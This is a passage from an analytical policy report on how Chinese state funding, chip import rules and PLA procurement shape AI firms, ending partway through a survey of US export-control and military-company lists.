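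McFaul and colleagues conclude that newcomers still face high barriers. But among AI contracts that the PLA awarded publicly, companies with no reported state ownership won 61 per cent of those they bid for, and SOEs won 63 per cent. This suggests that private firms compete quite well once they can bid. The figures don't count firms that gave up before bidding. They also miss many losing bids, because the notices name only the three most competitive bidders.

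### What state contracts do for AI firms

Government contracts can give a firm data as well as money. The best evidence comes from Chinese facial recognition, where police forces hire private firms to analyse video from street cameras. The firms can train their algorithms on that video and then use those algorithms in commercial products, such as software that tracks shoppers.

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested whether this happens. They identified 7,837 facial recognition firms and matched them to nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted each firm's new software in a government register and used a machine-learning model to separate commercial products from those meant for government customers.

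Their method is a "triple-differences" design. They compared firms' output before and after a first police contract, and then compared firms whose contracts came with a lot of data against firms whose contracts came with little. They called a contract "data-rich" if the local area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median. In simplified notation, they estimated:

yᵢₜ = Σ β₁·Tᵢₜ·Dataᵢ + Σ β₂·Tᵢₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ

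y is the total number of commercial products that firm i has released by half-year t. T is the time before or since the firm's first contract, and Data equals 1 if that contract was data-rich. α and γ remove the effects of general trends and of each firm's fixed characteristics, and ε is the error. Both β coefficients vary with T. β₂ measures the change around any police contract, and β₁ measures the extra change around a data-rich one.

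Three years after the contract, the data-rich group had released 1.9 more commercial products than the other group, an increase of 20.2 per cent over the pre-contract level. It had also released 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9 per cent. So the extra government work did not crowd out commercial work.

The main worry is that better firms may have won the better contracts. Firms in the data-rich group were older, better funded and had already released more software. However, their output had not been growing faster before the contract, and the result held when the economists controlled for several measures of firm quality. The causal claim is therefore fairly convincing for this industry. But camera density is only a proxy for the data a firm received, and the number of products is a weak measure of their quality.

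The result is harder to apply to today's language models, which developers train largely on text, or to the PLA, which probably guards its data more closely than a city police force does. Still, the study suggests why a private firm might want state work even when the fee is small. It also implies that commercial and government products can be built from the same data and algorithms, which makes it hard to restrict one without the other.

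### What state money does for AI firms

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) examines government guidance funds. These funds often invest through other funds, so the study traces their money through up to four layers of ownership. It covers 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in capital, which invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

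Government funds chose firms with weaker records than private funds did. At the time of investment, the privately backed firms had produced about three times as much AI software as the government-backed firms. The government-backed firms then increased their software output by around 500 per cent by the end of 2023, faster than the privately backed firms, though it is easier to grow quickly from a low base. The privately backed firms still produced more in total.

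Both government and private investors funded 4,115 of the AI firms, and the government invested first in about 71 per cent of these cases. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the firm directly rather than through another fund. The economists think private investors treat a direct investment as a signal that officials favour the firm.

This study is descriptive, so it can't show that the government money caused the growth. Officials may have picked firms that were about to grow anyway. The economists also defined AI broadly. They searched company registrations for terms such as "big data" and "automation", and found about 1.4 million AI firms. They caution that the returns may not justify the spending and that the funds create opportunities for corruption.

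State investment is common among Chinese start-ups, so having a government fund as a shareholder does not set an AI start-up apart. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) found in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* that government funds made up a growing part of Chinese venture capital after 2014. State money can, however, affect which chips a company may use.

### Who may use foreign chips

Beijing's import policy distinguishes between private and state-owned buyers, unlike the American licence requirement. In January 2026 Chinese officials were preparing to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 for selected commercial uses, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter* (2026). They planned to bar the chip from the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises. A state telecom operator would probably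 be excluded both as a state-owned enterprise and as critical infrastructure.

In late 2025 regulators similarly told new data centres that had received any state funds to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. China Economic Review's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* added that officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Because public money is so widespread, this guidance could also apply to a private company that builds a data centre with help from a city government.

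Private firms have had to wait for permission too:

- In September 2025 the internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). Nvidia had introduced this chip to get around American limits.
- In January 2026 officials first asked some companies to halt H200 orders, as RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders* reported. By the end of the month they had approved more than 400,000 of the chips for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026).
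- In May Nvidia's finance chief said that the H200 had still earned nothing in China. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be under 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).
- By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, a tenth of what Washington had cleared them to buy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland.

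The July permission also required companies to use H200s only for training models and to use Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model for its users), according to 권 (2026), in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*. Analysts cited by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, saw this as temporary relief from a shortage of training capacity, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

Nearly all of these reports rely on anonymous sources, so the exact rules are uncertain. Beijing's stated concerns are cybersecurity and the growth of its own chip industry. The ban on military and SOE use fits the concern about cybersecurity. Protecting the domestic chip industry better explains the pressure to keep purchased chips abroad, since a Chinese company's data is hardly safer in a foreign data centre.

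Universities have had access to the H200, but only in tiny quantities. Dozens of universities and research institutes have bought the chip or tried to, according to a Reuters review reposted by LexisNexis. In one project, researchers from the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities used four H200s. A state-run institute in Hefei wanted a server with eight. These quantities are enough for useful research, including military research, but far too small to train a leading language model.

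Large private firms can also use chips in foreign data centres. But Alibaba warned in November 2026 that the new American limits on remote access could affect some of its expansion plans abroad, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

### Who gets domestic chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese alternative, and the company runs many of them in its own cloud business. State telecom operators have bought Ascend servers in bulk, and iFlytek turned to Ascend for training after the United States put it on the Entity List. Firms seeking government and military contracts have also converged on Huawei hardware, according to Sun. But Huawei does not publish how it divides its output, and there is no good public evidence on whether state or military customers get priority when supplies are short.

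According to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, the Chinese government offered energy subsidies of up to 50 per cent to companies that bought domestic chips, partly because these chips use more electricity for the same work. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that officials had also considered requiring H200 buyers to purchase a certain share of domestic chips.

Developers have more than one Chinese chip supplier. More than ten Chinese chipmakers had a small SenseTime model running on their hardware the day it was released in November 2026, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), in the state-run Global Times. That shows good cooperation on software, but the companies may still be unable to make enough chips. Shortages have led AI developers to speed up work on their own chips, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Allow NVIDIA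 H200 Imports* (2026). Industry insiders told Yicai Global that the American rules of November 2026 could also disrupt supply in the short term (*Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*).

In 2025, JP Morgan forecast that Huawei would get the equivalent of 800,000 to 850,000 large dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) from Chinese producers in 2026. That would be up from 600,000 to 650,000 in 2025, but still a fraction of what China's AI sector wanted, according to Maginative's *China just Banned its Tech Giants from Buying NVIDIA Chips*. Actual output may have differed.

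Private firms can make up part of their shortfall in computing power with imported chips and data centres abroad. State-owned enterprises and defence conglomerates are officially limited to domestic chips, which gives them a reason to rent computing power or buy finished models from private firms with better hardware.

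## Who supplies AI to the Chinese military?

Among the organisations that regularly sell AI to the PLA, state-owned enterprises receive most of the money, but firms that report no state ownership win more contracts. McFaul and colleagues found this by analysing 2,857 public notices naming the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. The buyer was usually a PLA unit and occasionally a defence conglomerate.

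CSET's researchers counted a contract notice as AI-related if it might involve building or using an AI system, hardware that could run one, or collecting and labelling data. This definition covers drones, virtual reality trainers and logistics software as well as chatbots, but the researchers left out medical projects. They searched for Chinese terms such as "target recognition" and "large model". They then sorted the results once with further keywords and once with an OpenAI model, and a person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed.

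3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked up the 338 that had won two or more, and credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent company if the subsidiary's website named the parent.

### Counting contracts and counting money

The 338 repeat winners divide as follows, according to what they disclose about their ownership:

| | SOEs | Research institutions | Nontraditional vendors |
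|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 40 | 55 | 243 |
| Contracts won | about 410 | 423 | 764 |
| Published value | $242.9m | $43.4m | $100.8m |
| Share of published value | 63% | 11% | 26% |
| Average contract | $747,340 | $161,438 | $170,048 |
| Share of recorded bids that won | 63% | 61% | 61% |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the SOEs' total and average contract values and the share of their notices that give no price. The value shares are percentages of the $387.1 million that the three groups won in contracts with a published price.

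Nontraditional vendors make up 72 per cent of these suppliers, but they won about 48 per cent of the contracts and only 26 per cent of the money. The average SOE contract was worth more than four times as much as theirs. Research institutes inside the SOEs won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than the total value of the nontraditional vendors' 764 contracts. One institute, CETC's Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, won $5.1 million for a single big-data system, the value of thirty average contracts for a nontraditional vendor.

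The right measure depends on the purpose. An official who wants to screen the PLA's suppliers should count organisations, because each vendor is another company to investigate. Someone who wants to know whom the PLA depends on should start with how much it pays its suppliers. But price is a poor guide to military value, since a rack of servers may cost more than the targeting software that runs on it.

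The SOEs' 63 per cent share is also uncertain because it excludes the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract. These organisations received about $148 million, or 28 per cent of the $535.5 million in the whole dataset, and CSET did not classify them by ownership. If all of them were nontraditional vendors, such vendors would have 47 per cent of the total and SOEs 45 per cent. The true split probably lies between this and the reported one, since many of the single-contract winners are likely to be small firms.

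Missing prices affect these shares less. About 36 per cent of the research institutions' contracts have no published value, compared with 21 or 22 per cent for the other two groups. If unpriced contracts were worth the same on average as priced ones, the research institutions' share would rise from 11 to about 14 per cent and the SOEs' would fall to 61 per cent. But the PLA may be more likely to withhold the prices of large or sensitive projects, which would make the error larger.

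The nearly equal success rates in the last row of the table may overstate how often small firms win. The rates leave out bids ranked below the top three and cover only organisations that had won at least twice, so a firm that bid twenty times and never won doesn't lower its group's rate. More than 2,200 bidders won nothing. If most of them were small private firms, the real success rate for such firms is much lower than 61 per cent.

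PLA purchasing of AI is growing. Award notices rose from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 per cent, which the study misstates as 16 per cent. The published value of the contracts rose by 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, so the PLA was mostly buying more things, not more expensive ones. The comparison starts in May because CSET lacks some of the notices for the first four months of 2023.

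This evidence covers only the PLA's public purchases, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. Newcomers often lack the clearances for classified work, so the public notices probably overstate their role in military AI as a whole.

### The firms behind the label

Nontraditional vendors are typically young and small. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was making military-civil fusion a national priority. At least 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum shareholders have committed to invest. CSET can't say whether the policy encouraged people to found these firms or they simply appeared during a technology boom. Of the 338 organisations, 97 have their headquarters in Beijing and only five in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

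Some of the better-known vendors have large civilian businesses. JOUAV, a Sichuan company, makes drones that take off vertically and says it has customers in 40 countries. It won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment. Its products need little adaptation for military use. Defense One (2025) suggested that a crew without military training could use JOUAV's drones and thermal sensors to find other ships from a fishing boat at night, though no such use is known.

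PIESAT, which is listed in Shanghai, analyses images and radar data from satellites. Farmers and flood planners can use this analysis, but PIESAT also markets combat simulations and automatic target recognition, and it works with CETC and CASC. Its PLA contracts include $572,622 for a data analysis and AI system and $222,111 for a drone training simulator. An exporter could learn most of this from PIESAT's own marketing, without researching who owns the company.

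Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, shows how little the label "nontraditional vendor" may mean. Its founder had helped design two fighter jets at an institute in Chengdu that belongs to the state aircraft conglomerate AVIC. Soon after he set up Tengden in 2016, the governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily in it. The company has also signed cooperation agreements with defence organisations.

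Tengden could therefore pass for a private start-up, a company with state backing or an offshoot of the state aircraft industry. Its product, the TB-001, is a combat drone that the PLA Rocket Force has flown on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe it as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector selling the PLA a complete military system. An export official can tell whether Tengden supports the armed forces without settling who owns it.

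Tengden won six of the AI-related contracts, which are presumably worth little compared with its aircraft sales. Counting AI contracts is a poor way to measure how military a company is, because the count may leave out its main military product.

Universities are harder to sort, because most of the 55 research institutions in the table are civilian universities. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts and the Seven Sons won 114, which is unsurprising given their history. Among the civilian universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 contracts and Tsinghua won seven, one of them for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

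The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates the defence ties of more than 150 Chinese institutions. Of the 51 universities with at least two PLA contracts, it rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and did not rate the other eight. East China Normal University, which it rated low, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles map their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which it had not rated, won one for a prototype that helps a swarm navigate. These projects are small, but are applied military research. An exporter may therefore learn little about a particular laboratory from its university's general reputation.

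### What the PLA asks for

Award notices show who won the contract but often describe the product in only a few words. The PLA's requests for bids contain more detail. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, focusing on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

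In one request, the PLA sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other requests were for tools to find American ships and submarines, recognise people by the way they walk, and generate or detect deepfakes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Budgets were mostly small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, which suggests that the PLA was paying for experiments and prototypes.

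Many of the requests disclose a surprising amount about sensitive projects. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA writes them this way to reach commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry, which would otherwise not know what it wants. If so, small private firms should do well in the public part of the market, both because the PLA is advertising to them and because the jobs are small enough for them to handle. The big conglomerates have less reason to pursue a $150,000 software project.

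Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests doesn't give the share of orders the PLA fills, because the award data has gaps, the PLA may cancel a project or announce its winner privately, and one project can produce several notices. The requests also don't show whether a supplier delivered a working system. Probasco and colleagues don't cite the individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check them.

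### Who installs DeepSeek for the PLA?

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, after the period that both CSET studies cover. The best evidence for the following months is *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts to build them. Cheung and Lau suggest that private firms respond faster to a new technology, while state-owned enterprises tend to be cautious.

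The numbers are small and vary between sources. A Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung told Reuters he had analysed several hundred tenders. Reuters could not confirm his claim that the PLA was turning to contractors with all-Chinese hardware. Charles Sun's article for The Diplomat, reposted by QOSHE, calls these several hundred tenders "DeepSeek-specific", which seems to be a misreading. The PLA's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so even several hundred would be very few.

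Shanxi 100 Trust, the private firm that the PLA banned from bidding in February 2026, is the most prominent of these contractors. The Taiyuan firm has clearance for classified projects and is the only wholly private firm in an official scheme to replace foreign information technology with Chinese products. Cheung and Lau trace much of its revenue to defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan, with customers that include the PLA and the missile maker CASC. These contracts were all for AI hardware. Much of what 100 Trust sells is servers with Huawei chips, on which customers can run models developed by others, although commentators often present the firm as a builder of military AI.

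Sun argues that free models have changed what the PLA needs from a supplier. Because anyone can download DeepSeek, a firm gains much more from being able to install a model quickly than from having its own. This fits the short deadlines that Probasco and colleagues found. Sun also suggests that the purge of senior officers helps newcomers by breaking up old relationships between buyers and SOEs. That is plausible but has less evidence.

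Sun goes too far in concluding that private firms deliver most of China's military AI. In CSET's data, private firms won the most contracts, but SOEs earned far more among repeat suppliers. Winning a contract also doesn't prove that a firm can deliver, and 100 Trust's false bidding documents are a reason to doubt that some winners can. The PLA's Cyberspace Force, which runs cyber operations, announced a ban on 100 Trust that applies across all the services and also covers the firm's legal representative and bidding agent.

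The PLA is also unsure how useful DeepSeek is. The chair of the science committee at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft institute said his team was using it for research, and Beihang University filed a patent on using it to direct drone swarms against small, slow aircraft. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they thought would take human planners 48 hours. That speed is little evidence that the assessments were good.

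Other Chinese defence researchers have complained of uneven response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Specialists at an army academy found that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and described V3 as more compact than R1. The two models are the same size, so the academy may have tested a smaller derivative or misunderstood which model it had. A procurement notice that names DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence that the PLA has a reliable weapon based on it.

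### Selling a model and publishing one

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their models. A contractor can download a model, install it on servers inside a military network, connect it to a unit's documents and train it further on military data. The PLA pays the contractor. The model's developer receives no fee and no record of what users ask, and may never hear of the project.

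The PLA's specifications often point to this arrangement. In October 2024 the PLA wanted Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an account of a congressional investigation. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could support both DeepSeek and Qwen. A request for comments in May named models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and required all of them to work on an internal network with no internet connection. Because the request named four competing developers, the PLA was probably not negotiating with any of them.

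American companies use the same models in the same way. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that it ran customised versions of Qwen for customer support on computers in the United States. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. A PLA unit can likewise use Qwen without a contract with Alibaba.

A laboratory with its own engineers can also do without the contractor. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025 and wanted to use the models "DeepSeek-70B" and "Qwen-32B" in research on radar and infrared signatures. The first is almost certainly DeepSeek's retrained version of Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, but few people would call Meta a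 PLA supplier on that basis.

The strongest evidence that a developer was itself involved would be a contract in its own name. Other evidence would be a special version built for the military, engineers working at a PLA site, or military use of a closed model. Some versions of Qwen, for example, are closed and available only through Alibaba's cloud, so customers have to deal with Alibaba to use them. Cheung and Lau report no contract won by DeepSeek itself, and McFaul and Bresnick report none won by DeepSeek or Alibaba.

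McFaul and Bresnick think the PLA gains from China's civilian AI industry both by contracting with vendors and by adopting open models. They conclude that limiting Chinese developers' access to American chips would also slow military AI, because the PLA relies on commercial laboratories for the best models. This argument is reasonable for future models, but it doesn't apply to those already on PLA servers, which nobody can recall. It also doesn't depend on whether the developers have done anything for the military. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell from their documents how widely the PLA has adopted AI.

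### The allegations against DeepSeek and Alibaba

American officials have accused both companies of doing more than publishing models. In June 2025 a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to. The official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers, and had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not verify this, and DeepSeek did not respond.

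The 150 mentions add little evidence that DeepSeek supplies the PLA, since a PLA unit can name DeepSeek in a tender without asking the company. Notices can also repeat one another. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice for a cyber training range that would use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The congressional investigators cite a notice dated 10 July that uses the same two phrases, so both notices may concern the same project.

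The claim about technology services is more serious, because it would make DeepSeek a supplier in the ordinary sense. Officials have published no contract, payment or named institution to support it. They may have intelligence they can't release, but outsiders can't judge whether they do. DeepSeek's silence is not an admission, since the company rarely answers journalists.

According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, an earlier report by the House Select Committee on China found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, which the US government has designated as a Chinese military company. China Mobile also serves hundreds of millions of ordinary customers and has since invested in DeepSeek. The connection is a reason to worry about the data, but using a state phone company's network does not make DeepSeek a military contractor.

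In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the PLA access to customer data and AI services, and helped it with operations against American targets. Alibaba called the claims "complete nonsense", and the newspaper could not verify them. Providing such services would tie Alibaba much more closely to the PLA than letting it download Qwen, but the public has seen only a description of the memo, not the evidence.

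In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its 1260H list of 188 companies (Stan, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*, 2026). An Alibaba spokesperson responded that it was neither a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy (Global Times, *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). In its lawsuit Alibaba argues that the designation has "no basis in fact or law" and that the Pentagon did not follow a fair process.

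Alibaba and the US Defense Department are partly arguing about different things. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) explains that Congress wanted the list to include both companies that the military controls and those that contribute to China's defence industry. Alibaba could belong in the second category without ever having signed a contract with the PLA. Its denial that it is a military company is credible if "military company" means one run by or mainly for the armed forces. Its broader denial is harder to assess because Alibaba's cloud customer list is not public.

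After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China reported in November 2026 that people associated with a bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The bureau is thought to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare.

The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company, according to IANS. The visits are better evidence of a relationship than a procurement notice, which involves only the buyer, because they would require Zhipu's participation. They don't establish a sale, because the committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The report has a classified annex, so members of Congress may know more than the public does.

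## How do governments decide that a company is linked to the military?

The United States has four main instruments for marking a Chinese company as linked to the military. None of them requires proof that the company has sold anything to the PLA. Three departments run them, and each looks for something different:

| | Entity List | Military end-user rule | 1260H list | Treasury list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
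| Who decides | A committee of several departments | The exporter, or BIS | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | The Treasury |
| Test | Reasonable cause to believe the company acts, or may act, against US security or foreign policy | The company's work is intended to support military uses | Ties to certain Chinese state bodies, or a "military-civil fusion contributor" | The company works in China's defence or surveillance technology sector |
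| Main effect | Exports to it need a licence | Certain exports to it need a licence | The Pentagon can't buy from it | Americans can't trade its shares |
| Way off | Unanimous vote of the committee | The same committee, if BIS has named the company | Pentagon review or a lawsuit | Petition to the Treasury or a lawsuit |

### The Entity List

The committee behind the Entity List has members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes from the Treasury. It can add a company if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. American courts also require "specific and articulable facts" before a police officer can briefly stop someone in the street on suspicion, so the standard is far below proof.

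BIS often adds companies to the Entity List for helping China's military modernisation, but it also lists them for other reasons. It listed iFlytek in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, not over military sales. An exporter therefore has to read the reason for a listing before concluding anything about the company's links to the PLA.

The published reason for listing a company is usually only a sentence or two in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The company gets no hearing beforehand and does not see the evidence. It can ask in writing to be removed. A majority of the committee can add a company, but removal takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

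Courts offer listed companies little help. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's export control decisions from the law that usually lets judges review whether an agency had enough evidence. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but those arguments are much harder to win. The textile maker Esquel argued that BIS had exceeded its powers, and a federal appeals court refused it an injunction in 2022. This is probably why Chinese technology companies have mostly sued over the Pentagon's lists, even though BIS's Entity List restricts their supplies more.

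### The military end-user rule

Under section 744.21 of the EAR, the exporter is the first to decide whether a customer is a military end user. Besides the armed forces, military end users include the national police, intelligence bodies and anyone whose "actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses. The exporter needs a licence if it knows that the customer is a military end user or is aware of a high probability that it is, and deliberately not looking is no defence. BIS can also notify an exporter in writing that a particular customer is a military end user.

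BIS created a Military End User List in December 2020 to make military end users easier to identify. According to the Wisconsin Project, the list had 115 names in 2021, of which 71 were Chinese, mostly in aerospace and aviation. But the list was never meant to be complete, and an exporter who ships to an unlisted military end user can still break the law.

Because the rule sets no minimum share of military business, it is very hard to apply to a cloud company with a few PLA units among a million customers, though fairly easy to apply to a missile institute. Two exporters could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about the same company. A company that is not on a government list has no one to appeal to and must persuade its suppliers one by one that the rule doesn't cover it.

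For China, the rule has also covered only a specified range of controlled items, far fewer than many Entity List entries cover. It matters most for moderately sensitive equipment going to customers that BIS has not yet named.

### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to list "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. To be listed, a company must do some commercial business and meet at least one of two tests. *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) sets out the current wording of the first test.

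That test concerns ties to particular bodies, including the PLA, the police, the intelligence services and three civilian agencies: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the state asset owner SASAC, and the defence industry regulator SASTIND. A company meets the test if any of these bodies owns or controls it, if it acts on their behalf, or if it is "affiliated with" them. In December 2024 Congress defined affiliation as a "close formal or informal association".

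The other test is whether the company is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". A company can qualify, for example, by knowingly receiving state help through military industrial planning, holding a military production licence, having premises in a military-civil fusion zone, or advertising on a military procurement site. The 2024 amendments added official recognition as a "Single Champion", a title Chinese officials give to leading manufacturers of specialised products.

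The list began as little more than a report to Congress, but since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has not been allowed to buy from the companies on it. From 2027 its contractors will also be barred from supplying certain products that contain listed companies' goods or services, according to Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm. The Pentagon may not give contracts to a business whose lobbyists work for a listed company. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Energy have their own funding bans. These rules do not stop American firms from exporting to listed companies.

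The June 2026 update, which brought in Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, added more than twenty parent companies, Morrison Foerster (2026) reports. Because of the 2024 amendments, the Pentagon now has to publish a reason for each entry. These examples come from the copy of the list kept by USC, a university in Los Angeles:

| Company | Main business | Published reason, in short |
|---|---|---|
| NORINCO | Weapons | SASAC owns and controls it; affiliated with SASTIND and the PLA |
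| JOUAV | Drones | Affiliated with MIIT and the PLA; a "Little Giant"; in a fusion zone |
| China Telecom | Phone networks, cloud | SASAC owns and controls it |
| CRRC | Trains | SASAC owns it indirectly |
| JA Solar | Solar panels | A "Little Giant" and a "Single Champion" |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment, chips | Affiliated with MIIT; indirectly affiliated with SASAC |
| Alibaba | Online retail, cloud | Affiliated with MIIT; indirectly affiliated with SASAC |

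State ownership is the only published reason for listing CRRC and China Telecom. The Pentagon's list therefore cannot be used to tell civilian state-owned enterprises from military suppliers, because the law treats civilian state-owned enterprises as a kind of military supplier. JA Solar's listing rests only on government awards. One such award, "Little Giant", is a title for promising small and medium-sized manufacturers, and more than ten thousand Chinese companies have it.

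Alibaba's entry is hard to assess. MIIT regulates the Chinese internet, so every large online company deals with it constantly, and the Pentagon has not said publicly what made Alibaba's relationship with the ministry a close association. DeepSeek is not on the list, although the PLA has requested its models by name in dozens of procurement documents.

The reasons still help exporters tell these companies apart, which the list of names alone does not do. They show that the Pentagon connects JOUAV and NORINCO to the PLA itself, but does not publicly do so for CRRC or Alibaba.

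The Pentagon must review the list at least once a year, and a company can ask to be removed. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, petitioned for removal after its first listing in 2022, and the Pentagon refused. The drug research company WuXi AppTec briefed officials in August 2024, answered their questions in writing, and did not appear on the next list. It made its case again in November 2025, after the law had changed, but the Pentagon listed it in June 2026.

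### The Treasury list

Americans may not buy or sell the publicly traded shares and bonds of companies on the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies, though they may still trade goods with them. Separate rules cover private investment in Chinese AI firms. Under the current test, which President Biden set in June 2021, a company qualifies for the list if it works or has worked in China's defence or surveillance technology sector, or if it owns or belongs to a company that does. The Treasury decides in consultation with the State Department and, where it sees fit, the Pentagon.

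This definition of a military company is narrower than the Pentagon's in one way, because building trains for SASAC is not defence work. It is broader in another, because a firm that sells cameras only to the police can qualify. It also covers companies that have left the defence business.

Despite their similar names, the lists overlapped only partly in 2021. That year the Wisconsin Project compared the Treasury list, the Pentagon's 1260H list and the older Pentagon list that preceded them, and found that only 20 of 86 companies were on all three. The Treasury and 1260H lists together named 67 companies, 39 of which were on both. Both lists have changed since, and the 1260H list has grown a great deal, so the overlap today may be quite different.

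### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit laboratory that the science ministry and the Beijing city government helped to set up in 2018. It publishes language models and software tools that other researchers use freely. In March 2025 BIS added it to the Entity List as part of a group that BIS linked to advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for customers close to China's military industry. BAAI said it was shocked, that the decision had no factual basis, and that BIS should withdraw it.

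The Entity List test does not depend on ownership or profit, so BAAI's complaint that BIS had listed a private, non-profit institute does not answer the charge. BAAI's denial of the allegations would answer it, but outsiders cannot compare that denial with BIS's evidence because BIS has published none. BIS needed only reasonable cause to believe there was a significant risk, so it is quite possible that BIS met this standard and that BAAI has never worked for the PLA.

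The other instruments give different results for the same laboratory. BAAI is not on the Pentagon's June 2026 list, perhaps because the law covers only organisations that do some business in the United States. A Treasury listing would have no effect, because BAAI is a non-profit and has no shares to trade. Under the military end-user rule, exporters would have to judge BAAI's work for themselves, though they would be foolish to ignore what BIS had said.

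When the Pentagon listed Alibaba, the company became a "Chinese military company" in American law, but it was not on the Entity List, and an exporter could apply to sell it H200s under the ordinary rules for China.

### How much evidence do courts require?

The first court rulings came in 2021, under a 1998 law that covered companies "affiliated with" the PLA or a Chinese ministry. President Trump had recently barred Americans from investing in any company the Pentagon listed under that law. The phone maker Xiaomi sued. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's heavy investment in 5G and AI, and on an award its founder, Lei Jun, had received from MIIT for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics".

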